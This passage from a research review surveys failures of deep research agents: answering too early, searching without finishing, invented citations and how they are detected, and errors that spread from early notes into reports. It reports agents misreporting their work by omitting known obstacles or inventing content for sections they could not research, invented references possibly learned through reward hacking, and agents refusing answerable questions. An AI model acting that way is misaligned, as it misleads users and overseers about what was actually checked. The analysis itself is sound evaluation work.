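Sin and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), scores every action against a teacher program that has the exact probabilities but not the cylinder's location. With two cups left, the teacher calculates that naming one now is right half the time, while lifting one more reveals the location. The reward is the log of the probability that the teacher assigns to the agent's action. Lifting another cup scores about 0. Naming cup 4 scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is under it, so the agent isn't rewarded for a lucky guess.

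The method also samples several actions from the same point in a run and compares each with the average of the others. This avoids penalizing the careful steps before a bad guess, which GRPO with an outcome reward would penalize along with the guess.

The table shows how all the episodes ended for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B, as percentages. "Early" means before the evidence was sufficient.

| Training | Right, enough evidence | Right, early | Wrong, early | Wrong, enough evidence | No answer |
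|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 11.5 | 74.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| None, with a belief line | 10.1 | 13.4 | 72.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 9.3 | 11.5 | 77.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| RLVB | 36.1 | 8.0 | 32.4 | 14.1 | 9.4 |

Training with the outcome reward barely changed the share of episodes with early answers, which went from 86% to 89%. On these hard tasks, many groups of runs contained no success, so they gave GRPO no learning signal. RLVB reduced the share to 40%. After training, the three models answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and the belief line listed several possibilities.

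The trained agents' accuracy on the games rose by 18.1 points because they waited for more evidence before answering. According to Sin and colleagues, answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, while lower accuracy at the same level of evidence took away 8.5. Each step was about as informative as before training, and the agents often misread observations that already settled the answer.

The reward also drops by about 7 points for an early answer but usually by only 0.2 for an unnecessary extra step. This imbalance probably contributed to the rise in episodes without an answer.

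### What happens when the belief itself earns a reward

The basic reward does not depend on the belief line. In a variant of the reward, Sin and colleagues also scored how closely the line matched the exact probabilities. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-4B. The three trained versions of the model used a smaller sample of situations than the run above.

| What the reward scores | Games | Window puzzles | Kitchen tasks |
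|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained, with a belief line) | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| The action | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| The action and the stated belief | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| The stated belief | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

Rewarding only the stated belief didn't improve the agent on the games and made it worse on the other two benchmarks. Adding the belief reward to the action reward didn't help either, although the stated belief then matched the evidence on 57% of turns in the games instead of 39%.

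The agent trained with the belief reward came to rely too much on its belief line. When the line named a single answer, the agent gave that answer 98% of the time if the evidence left only one possibility, and 95% of the time if it left several. For the agent trained with the action reward alone, these figures were 83% and 44%. That agent wrote less accurate beliefs but was much better at holding back when they were wrong.

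This suggests that training a research agent to state its confidence may not improve its decisions. Applying RLVB to web research would be difficult because no program can calculate the probability of every possible answer to an open question. The habit of waiting did carry over to the kitchen tasks, even though the simulator couldn't calculate exact probabilities and the agents hadn't been trained on them. Accuracy on those tasks rose by 14 to 33 points across the three models. But the web is much messier than a simulated kitchen, and no experiment has tested the method on text search.

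A simple reminder was less dependable. Sin and colleagues automatically rejected the untrained agent's first answer and prompted it to check whether it had enough evidence. This raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points on the kitchen tasks but changed it by at most 1.9 points on the other two benchmarks. On tasks like the one with the cups, the agent usually repeated its first answer.

### Searching on after finding the answer

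The opposite failure is to keep searching despite already having the answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* with BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They put decisive passages into the agent's instructions at the start of a run, and the agent could still search for up to 20 rounds. In half of the runs, the conversation also contained a wrong guess the model had made earlier.

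The agent built on Nemotron-3-Nano-30B answered correctly in only 21 of 51 runs. In 19 runs, it searched until it reached the limit and then returned nothing, even when the software took away its tools and asked for a final answer. With the same passages and questions but no search tool, it was right 89% of the time. The other agent, built on Qwen3.5-35B, answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, although it still made about eight searches per run.

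Eight searches aren't necessarily wasteful, because the agent had no way to know that the passages were reliable. Checking them is what a careful researcher would do. Nemotron's problem was that it never finished. It also failed to give a usable answer in about 61% of the runs without the decisive passages, compared with 49% of the runs with them. So the evidence made it only slightly more likely to stop and answer. (A few of these failures were trivial, such as an answer line in bold type that the scoring program didn't accept.)

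The samples are small, and Pagadala and colleagues chose questions that each model had answered wrongly before. They also ran a much larger experiment without search, in which four models received either all the relevant passages or passages on the same subject that didn't contain the answer. The table shows how often each model declined to answer.

| Model | Abstained, passages without the answer | Abstained, passages with the answer |
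|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The results depend heavily on the model. Three of the models responded to whether the answer was present, with gaps of 30 to 57 points. The models Yang and colleagues tested had gaps of only 5 to 10 points, but they had to search for their own evidence. It is easier to notice that supplied passages lack an answer than to decide whether one more search would find it.

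Nemotron almost never abstained when it had no search tool, but it often failed to answer when it had one. A single measure of "overconfidence" would therefore describe it poorly. An agent without a sensible rule for stopping can answer too readily in one setting and too rarely in another.

Even Gemma abstained less often when the conversation included its own earlier wrong answer. Without a guess in the conversation, it abstained on 383 questions whose passages didn't contain the answer. When Pagadala and colleagues added the wrong answer, worded confidently, Gemma adopted it on 160 of those questions. A deep research agent keeps its earlier reasoning in its context throughout a run, so a confident early guess could have a similar effect.

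### Stopping and reporting in frontier agents

Stronger agents also stop too soon. Liu and colleagues examined 1,267 documentation changes written by agents that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 33.1% of them, the agent had missed decisive evidence in the project's files and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 26.3%, which may overlap with the first group, it had read relevant evidence but misinterpreted it or generalised too far. For example, one agent wrote that a new version of the Helm software uses a certain update method by default, but this is true only for new installations, and older ones keep the previous method.

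The agents didn't make noticeably more tool calls on harder tasks (the correlation between difficulty and number of calls was only 0.03). Some runs were long even though the agent stopped investigating early, because it then spent a long time polishing an incomplete draft. The agents did documentation work without internet access, so the percentages may not transfer to web research, though both kinds of work require deciding when to stop reading and start writing.

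An agent may also notice that something is missing and not tell the user. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If an agent did this in a research report, readers couldn't tell a claim it had checked from one whose source it couldn't open.

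## Invented references: how common they are and whether training causes them

A reader who clicks on a citation and gets an error page can't tell whether the page went offline or never existed. The agent may have found a real page that was later taken down, but if the page never existed, the model made up a plausible address, much as it might make up a date.

### Telling dead links from invented ones

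Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to distinguish dead links from invented ones. Their program first requests each link and counts it as non-resolving if the server doesn't respond or returns an error other than 403, which usually means that a site is blocking automated visitors. For each non-resolving link, it then searches the archive for a copy of the page from any date. If it finds one, the page once existed, so the link counts as dead. Otherwise, the link counts as invented.

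They applied this test to reports that ten systems had written for the 100 research tasks of DeepResearch Bench. Two were deep research agents, and the other eight were ordinary models that could search the web while answering. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so they are several generations old.

| System | Links checked | Non-resolving | Invented, by this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's deep research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
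| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models with search | 296 to 402 each | 5.4% to 8.8% | 5.4% to 8.8% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 models with search | 1,609 and 2,433 | 5.9% and 5.4% | 4.8% and 4.6% |
| Two Claude Sonnet models with search | 641 and 1,735 | 7.8% and 8.5% | 3.0% and 3.2% |

The two deep research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-assisted models. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's product, so the combined rate mostly reflects that product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of the search-assisted models from OpenAI or Google. Only one deep research product did badly, which is much weaker evidence that long research itself leads to invention than if both had.

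Google's agent also cited more pages per report, about 113 to OpenAI's 41. If the rates are right, a typical report from Google's agent contained about 15 invented links, and one from OpenAI's contained one or two. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several retrieved pages into one that doesn't exist, and that OpenAI may restrict its agent to citing pages it has visited. They couldn't inspect how either product works, so both suggestions are guesses.

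### Where the test errs

The archive doesn't contain every page, so if a real page vanished before the archive saved it, the test counts the link as invented. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but this error makes the rates too high, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

Server behavior can also distort the results. Some servers return an ordinary page for any address, so an invented link seems to work and the rate comes out too low. The program also treated a server's request to slow down as a failure, which can make the rate too high. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclassified links from another experiment in a real browser. Nearly all the links that had returned such requests led to pages that were online, as did about half of those that had given connection errors, counting pages behind paywalls.

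The results for OpenAI's four search-assisted models also look odd. About 109 of their links didn't work, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models made up every bad link. But any search index contains some pages that have since gone offline, and the archive should have copies of at least a few. A technical fault could also produce this result, for instance if each address carried a tracking tag that kept the archive from recognising it.

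### How often newer systems invent links

Knowing which links came from a search engine makes it easier to judge the size of the error. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) had this information for conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek (*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*). They used a stricter version of the same test, in which a link could be judged invented only if it returned an explicit "not found" response.

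| Assistant | Links cited | Flagged as invented | Flagged, and not among the search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 168,510 | 3,277 (1.9%) | 87 |
| Claude | 5,668 | 68 (1.2%) | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 132 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Grok | 1,950 | 5 (0.3%) | 0 |

A model can't have invented a link that its search engine returned, so about 97% of ChatGPT's flagged links were probably either real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them or faulty entries in the search index. The other 87 flagged links amount to about one in 1,900 cited links. Invented links therefore seem to be very rare in chats with search, although the test left roughly a tenth of the links unclassified. These chats usually involve much less research than a deep research report.

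If up to 2% of genuine search results look invented, the older audit's rates of 3% to 3.5% for the Claude models and OpenAI's agent may include few links that were really invented. The 13.3% for Google's agent is much harder to explain this way, although the older test counted more kinds of failure and would have raised more false alarms. Nobody seems to have compared that agent's links with the pages it retrieved.

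Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 newer models as research agents, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tried to open every link. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 94% and 100% of links worked. The failures include paywalls, blocked visits and dead pages, so at most about 6% of any of these models' links were invented, not counting invented links that happened to lead to a live page.

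However, a working link may not support the claim it is cited for. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the cited pages supported only 48% of its claims. The best model on this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 77%. The scoring applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so some failures may be sentences the citation was not meant to cover. With current models, a reader who only checks that the links open will miss most of the bad citations.

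### A link checker and a model that ignored it

Software can easily check whether a page exists. Rao and colleagues released a short program called urlhealth that labels a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They let three models call it while answering 435 expert questions, so the models could replace bad links before giving a final answer.

| Model | Non-resolving links without the checker | With the checker |
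|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These reductions are probably somewhat overstated. In the experiment without the checker, Rao and colleagues took the links from the search tools' results, which included pages that the models may never have cited. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question on the full question set, but 11 when it used the checker. Part of the drop may therefore come from counting different links. In a second set of figures in the paper, dead and probably invented links add up to 2.4% for GPT-5.1, perhaps because that set includes links that the model proposed and then dropped. The checker also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links.

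A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing the same flagged links, for up to 14 rounds on a question. Its final answers still contained 48 invented links, and about 7.5% of its links still didn't work.

A checker of this kind could also hide unsupported claims, because a model can satisfy it by replacing an invented link with any live page on the same subject, whether or not that page supports the sentence. A reader who clicked on the invented link would at least have noticed a problem.

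### Does training teach models to invent references?

Audits of finished products can't show why models invent references, but training is one possible cause. An answer with invented references looks as well supported as one with real references to a grader who never opens the sources. If graders like this determine the reward, training could teach a model to supply references whether or not they exist. That would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to assess.

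Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea on 900 questions in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered the predictions and analysis before any model had answered. The questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third ask about well-known works, a third ask about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third have no correct source.

The study's main analysis follows three series of open models through training: Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Each series starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which moves it towards the better of two answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, similar to the outcome rewards used for search agents.

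The models had no search tool, so every reference came from memory. Each of the 12 models answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. A program looked up the references in scholarly and legal databases, and a judge model with web search reviewed those the program couldn't confirm.

On questions about obscure works, the share of answers with at least one invented reference rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% after the last stage of training. Both figures are estimates from a statistical model.

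Most of the rise in invented references came early in training. Across all the questions, the odds that an answer contained one were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as for the base models, 17 times as high after preference training, and still 17 times as high after the last stage. The odds that an answer cited anything at all changed in the same pattern.

| Answers with any reference | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Last stage |
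|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rate of invented references doesn't show that they were careful. Fine-tuning taught them to cite, and without a search tool they often made up references.

The last training stage matters most for whether reinforcement learning causes hallucination, because it is the stage most like the training of search agents. The flat result there suggests that this stage did not make invented references more common. But it rewarded answers that a program can verify, and that reward may have had little to do with references.

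### What happens when a user asks for references

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing the prompt but not the model. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. The table gives the estimated share of answers with an invented reference.

| Prompt | Base models | Models after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
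| Question and a request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |
| Change | −8.3 points | +39.5 points |

The gap between the two changes, 39.5 − (−8.3), is the 47.8-point interaction that Naboulsi reports. It was large in all three subject areas.

The drop for the base models is less meaningful than it looks, because they mostly responded to the request by not citing anything. When Naboulsi later added three more models, the rate for one of the base models, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72%, as it had for the trained models. With those models included, the interaction was 41.5 points, almost all of it from the rise in the trained models.

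Requests for citations might also lead to more invented references simply by making answers longer. To test this, another prompt called for at least three detailed paragraphs without mentioning sources. The trained models invented references in 45% of those answers, 28 percentage points less than when the prompt called for citations, so length explains only part of the effect.

The number of references explains more of it. An answer counts against the model if even one reference is invented, so every extra reference adds to the risk. If each reference had a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with one reference would fail 40% of the time, and an answer with two would fail 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. In the larger set of models, the odds ratio for the interaction fell from 6.75 to 2.28 when Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references. This adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of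 the request from the effect of the number of references, because the request itself leads models to give more references.

The fourth prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. Across all 12 models, the share of answers with at least one reference fell from 68% with the question alone to 32% with this prompt. The effect varied a lot between models.

### The prediction that failed

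Naboulsi had predicted that training would increase invented references most on questions about obscure works, because these have a real source that the model is unlikely to remember.

Instead, the odds of an invented reference rose with each stage of training at nearly the same rate for obscure works as for well-known ones. The ratio between the two rates was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). But with only 12 models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered. Adding the three extra models raised that chance to 83% and changed the ratio to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

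The failure is only weak evidence against reward hacking. A grader who never checks references would reward invented ones on easy and hard questions alike, so such a grader could also produce a broad rise. But because reward hacking is compatible with both a concentrated rise and a broad one, neither gives it much support.

### Citation count as a misleading signal

Naboulsi also tested which answers would score higher if the grader didn't check whether references exist. A simple scoring model used only four surface features of each answer: the number of references, their format, and how plausible the authors' names and the venues looked. In 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, it scored the final model's answer higher than the base model's 86% of the time.

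Almost all of this preference came from the number of references. When Naboulsi compared only answers with the same number of references, the rate dropped to 51.6%, and 856 of the 904 pairs were ties. Realistic formatting and plausible names made hardly any difference.

This result is limited because the scoring model was trained on Tülu answers, half from base models and half from fully trained ones. It presumably learned that fully trained models cite more, then detected the same pattern in OLMo 2. The result shows that a reward for the number of references would favour the models that invent more of them, but not that anyone used such a reward to train these models.

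Counting citations is a poor way to judge research reports too. In Rao and colleagues' audit, Google's agent cited the most pages and had the highest rate of apparently invented links. But the relationship isn't consistent, since OpenAI's agent cited about 41 pages per report and had a lower rate than GPT-4.1, which cited about three. Onweller and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the most citations of the 14 models they compared, had the lowest share of supported claims among the models from the three large companies, at 39%.

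Searching more did not make citations more accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links still worked.

### Why this doesn't show that rewards cause invention

Instruction-following explains Naboulsi's results at least as well as reward hacking does. Further training makes models much better at doing what a prompt asks. If a user asks for two citations and the model can't search, it can comply only by writing down whatever it remembers, and some of that will be wrong. This can happen without any reward for fake references. Naboulsi acknowledges this and answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven".

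The study also compared models that other teams had already trained, without varying any reward. The training stages differ in data and methods as well as rewards, and most of the rise appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. If the example answers used for fine-tuning contained references, the models may have learned to imitate how references look.

A better experiment would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for the number of references and the other only for references that exist. It would also need versions with and without search. Chen and colleagues came closest by training a medical agent with different rewards, but the agent cited numbered search results, so it had little opportunity to invent a source.

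Naboulsi's models couldn't search, so the 56.7% figure is very weak evidence of how often deep research agents invent references. An agent with search results in its context can copy a web address from them, and donated ChatGPT conversations suggest it nearly always does. The 56.7% figure is more relevant to an agent whose search has failed but whose prompt or reward still requires a citation. No one has measured how often agents invent references in that situation.

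The exact rates are also uncertain. In a check against Naboulsi's own labels for 150 references, the automated grading caught 78% of the invented ones, but about one in five of the references it flagged as invented were not. Partway through the grading, the share of references that the judge model labeled as invented rose from 37% to 49% and never returned to its earlier level. This shift didn't depend on the training stage of the models being graded, so it probably doesn't explain the large differences between stages.

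A simple classifier that read Tülu 3 8B's internal activations while the model was writing a reference could usually distinguish invented references from real ones, with an AUC of 0.89 on new questions. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The first result suggests that software might flag some invented references before looking anything up, but it comes from a compressed copy of one small model and doesn't show that the model knows which references are fake.

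### Invented references in published work

Invented references already appear in published scientific papers. An audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covered nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, they checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

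Only about one reference in 24,000 is fabricated, but the rate is growing quickly. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The figure was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The true numbers are probably higher, because the audit included only references with a PubMed identifier, and a made-up reference is less likely to have one. Also, as Practical Neurology notes, Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed.

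Hallucinated references also appear outside medicine. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit that Rao and colleagues cite, found them in 0.28% of papers at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 2.59% in 2025. In a survey from *GhostCite* (2026), which Rao and colleagues also cite, 87% of researchers said they always verify references from AI tools, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

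The *Lancet* audit doesn't establish whether AI produced the references or which tools the authors used. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but a chatbot answering from memory is at least as likely a source as a deep research agent. Journals have been slow to respond, and Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

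## How errors spread from early research steps to the final report

An error in a research report may begin as a wrong note that the agent made early in its research. Checking the finished report can reveal the error but not where it began, so Zhan and colleagues built DeepHalluBench (January 2026) to also check the plans and notes that an agent produces along the way. They ran six deep research agents on 100 tasks. Five were commercial products from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba (Qwen) and xAI (Grok), and the sixth was an open-source agent from Salesforce.

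### Four kinds of fault

Zhan and colleagues treat a run as a loop in which the agent plans, searches and summarises, with the final report as the last summary. They sort faults by stage and by whether the agent did something wrong or left something out. The examples below all use the lighthouse question, except for the job search.

| Stage | Did something wrong | Left something out |
|---|---|---|
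| Summarising | *Claim hallucination*: the agent notes that Morrow came from Kelling, which no page supports, or cites the heritage register for a fact that only the biography contains | *Noise domination*: the agent retrieves Morrow's biography but writes only about lighthouse lamps |
| Planning | *Action hallucination*: the agent plans an irrelevant search, repeats an old one, or looks up Kelling's river because of its false note | *Restriction neglect*: a user asks for full-time jobs, and the agent never checks the hours |

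Claim hallucinations are the only type that fits the usual meaning of "hallucination". A repeated search wastes time, and an ignored page makes a report incomplete, but neither adds a false statement to the report.

### How the benchmark takes a run apart

Most of these products have no affordable API that returns a full log, so Zhan and colleagues saved the web pages where each product displays its progress. Language models then split the plans into single actions, the summaries into single claims with their citations, and the user's question into separate conditions. For example, a note that a company lists a job in two cities becomes two claims.

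The instructions for this step exclude speculative language, so "This approach likely improved performance by 15%" yields no claim. If an agent wrote "Morrow probably came from Kelling", that statement would not be checked.

For each claim in the report, the program looks for support in the cited pages and, if it finds none, in everything else the agent retrieved. If only the other material supports the claim, the agent cited the wrong source, and if nothing does, the agent made the claim up. Claims in the agent's working notes can also count as supported if they follow reasonably from earlier supported claims. A small entailment model handles the clearest cases and a larger language model handles the rest. The larger model is instructed to accept claims in unclear cases, so the measured error rates are probably somewhat too low.

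To measure ignored evidence, the program groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. An ignored cluster adds a penalty of

size × (number of less relevant clusters that the agent used) / rank

and the program divides the total by roughly the worst possible total. Suppose an agent retrieves five clusters of equal size, uses the second, fourth and fifth, and ignores the first and third. With a size of 1, the penalties are 1 × 3/1 = 3 and 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The worst choice would have been to ignore the top two, for a total of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the score is 3.67/4.5, or about 0.81. An agent that ignored only the two least relevant clusters would score 0.

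The planning checks are simpler. A language model reads each action alongside the question and the earlier steps, and decides whether the action is irrelevant, repetitive or based on a false claim. The program also matches each action to the conditions it addresses and counts any unmatched condition as neglected.

### Do the automatic checks agree with people?

Zhan and colleagues tested the claim checker on two datasets of claims labelled by people. It agreed with the labels on 95.2% of claims about Wikipedia facts (FEVER) and 87.3% of scientific claims (SciFact-Open). They had tuned two of the checker's settings on FEVER, so the SciFact-Open figure may better indicate its accuracy on unfamiliar web pages.

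Two annotators checked the parts that no dataset covers by examining 20 full trajectories, which contained about 8,800 actions and claims. They reviewed how the software had divided the text and judged the plans, and whether later errors depended on the earlier ones the software had linked them to. The annotators agreed well (0.83, where 0 is chance). In the first round, they found problems in 71% of the units they reviewed. Zhan and colleagues revised the instructions and repeated the process twice, and the share fell to 46% and then to about 4%.

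The 4% is probably too optimistic. The description suggests that all three rounds used the same 20 trajectories, which would mean the researchers tested the instructions on the same cases they had used to adjust them. A fourth round on new trajectories would have shown how well the checks work in general.

### One error on its way into the report

Suppose the lighthouse agent reads a snippet about Morrow's office in Kelling and notes that Morrow came from there. DeepHalluBench would mark this note as fabricated. The agent then plans to find out which river flows through Kelling. The plan is sensible but rests on the false note, so the benchmark would count it as a propagated error. The agent opens a gazetteer, reads that Kelling lies on the Sorrel, and records this correctly. Its final report states that the Sorrel flows through "Morrow's home town of Kelling".

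All of the agent's work after the first note was competent. Its search for Kelling's river found a real source it can cite, which makes the report look better researched than it is. The answer, the Sorrel, is still correct.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a real run in which the agent found the correct essay title, but its report repeated an unsupported claim that it had independently verified seven talks and all the other conditions. Many of the models asked to find the errors in this run reported none, apparently because the answer was right. GPT-5.4 found the faulty steps, as did two other models when used with a method called DRIFT.

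A failed tool call can have the same effect as a false note. In a comparison by the AI company FutureSearch, OpenAI's agent had to find the source of a claim from CyberSeek, a website with an interactive map. It couldn't read the map, gave up, and named the wrong source, although it had mentioned the correct one, Lightcast's job postings data, along the way. Perplexity's agent kept going and identified Lightcast. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sorts the failures in 1,000 reports into 14 types. Some errors it covers arise during the writing, but one pattern, as The Decoder describes it, starts much earlier, when an agent plans to analyse a database and can't access it. The agent then fills the planned section with invented content.

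### Results for the six agents

Half of the 100 tasks are open-ended and half have a short answer. Zhan and colleagues took 75 from existing benchmarks, choosing those that caused the most faults in a trial run, and wrote the other 25 to have no answer. The results here come from the first version, which used Google's agent for the trial run. This may have made the tasks unusually hard for that agent. The revised version uses two open-source agents instead.

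| Agent | Claims made up or wrongly cited | Ignored-evidence score | Faulty actions | Conditions neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 21.7% | 0.28 | 1.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenAI | 22.1% | 0.31 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Perplexity | 22.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen | 23.1% | 0.24 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Grok | 27.4% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 32.3% | 0.10 | 2.9% | 28.8% |

The first four agents are practically tied on claims, since the 1.4-point gap between them is much smaller than the checker's error rate. They differ more in what they left out. OpenAI's agent addressed nearly every condition, while Salesforce's missed more than a quarter.

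The agents' claims also failed in different ways. For OpenAI's and Grok's agents, most failures were unsupported claims, which made up about 15% of all claims. For Salesforce's agent, over 20% of claims had support somewhere in the retrieved pages but not in the page it cited. Both kinds of citation are equally useless to a reader, but the second kind is easier to repair.

Zhan and colleagues rank the agents by the average of the four columns, which puts Qwen first (0.149) and OpenAI second (0.155). Salesforce's agent has the most bad claims but still comes fourth of the five agents with a full set of scores, because it ignored so little of what it retrieved. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it retrieved a narrower set of pages in the first place. The average is therefore a poor guide to which report to trust.

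### Refusing the wrong questions

Zhan and colleagues created tasks with no answer by changing one detail of a solvable question. One solvable question was to name the first footballer from an African country to play in the English Premier League, given several facts about the player's career and family. They changed the player's star sign from Taurus to Scorpio, so the correct response is to report that no answer exists.

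The table counts responses to the 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable questions. The middle column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Answered correctly | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Perplexity's agent refused more of the answerable questions than of the unanswerable ones. This doesn't support Zhan and colleagues' conclusion that it was one of only two agents, along with OpenAI's, that could tell the two kinds apart. All seven of Gemini's refusals were on answerable questions. An agent that refused everything would have got 25 of the 50 questions right, more than any of the six agents did.

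The test is also a little unfair. Someone who asks about a Scorpio footballer has probably misremembered a detail, and the most helpful reply might be the player's name with a note about the star sign.

### Do early errors cause later ones?

To study how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues drew a graph for each run, with an arrow from each error to any error that came from it. They used an entailment model to link two false claims if the earlier one implied the later one, and they linked a false claim to an action if the action relied on it. Only Gemini's, OpenAI's and Salesforce's agents showed enough of their work for this analysis.

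Zhan and colleagues divided the runs into thirds. For Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain fell in the first third, a pattern the researchers call early-stage cascading. Salesforce's agent was more stable early on, but over 40% of its errors came in the last third, which they attribute to trouble with long contexts.

By itself, the 57% seems to be very weak evidence that early steps are especially prone to error, because a chain always starts with its earliest error. Suppose that two linked errors fall at random points in a run. The earlier one misses the first third only if both do, which has a probability of (2/3)², or 44%. So 56% of chains with two errors would start in the first third even if early steps were no more error-prone than late ones, and for chains of three the figure would be 70%. Errors aren't really spread at random, so these figures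 are only a rough baseline.

A link also does not prove that one error caused the other. An agent may write "Kelling" in its notes and again in its report because it misremembers Morrow's biography, and it might have made the second error without the first. False claims rarely led to faulty plans. This happened most often with Gemini's agent, but only in about one action in 60.

For the short-answer tasks, a language model also read each failed run and picked the earliest error that caused the wrong answer. For most agents, this was usually a made-up claim in the working notes. The instructions sensibly exclude errors that the agent later abandoned. But they also state that the final answer is wrong, which may encourage the model to blame some error, and the human audit did not cover these judgments. *AgentHallu* (2026), another benchmark for identifying the step that caused a hallucination,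 uses four language models to label each run independently.

A real test would correct the early error, let the agent continue from that point, and see whether the report improves. Pagadala and colleagues came closer to this when they inserted Gemma's own earlier wrong answers into the conversation. Gemma often adopted them, which shows that early errors can spread, but Gemma had no search tool it could use to correct itself.

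### The Anchor Effect and Homogeneity Bias

Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents may ignore good evidence partly because they rely on what they found first, which they call the Anchor Effect. Searches late in the run returned more relevant pages, but far fewer of the retrieved passages supported any of the agent's claims, and the ignored-evidence score peaked in the last third. They suggest that an agent may start ignoring new material once its context is full of early findings.

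Some of this drop is to be expected, since a sensible researcher needs fewer new facts near the end and may search only to confirm old ones. The rise in ignored evidence is harder to explain this way, because that score accounts for relevance.

Homogeneity Bias is a preference for information that appears many times over information that appears once. The clusters of passages that Gemini's agent used averaged 4.0 passages, and those it ignored averaged 2.5. If this is a real preference, it would help explain why repeated false claims fooled the agents tested by Yang and colleagues. It would also mean that an agent can overlook the one page that contradicts all the others.

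However, the benchmark's counting method could produce the same result without any bias. A cluster counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger cluster is more likely to count. If an agent used each passage with 20% probability, regardless of its content, it would use 20% of one-passage clusters and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of four-passage clusters.

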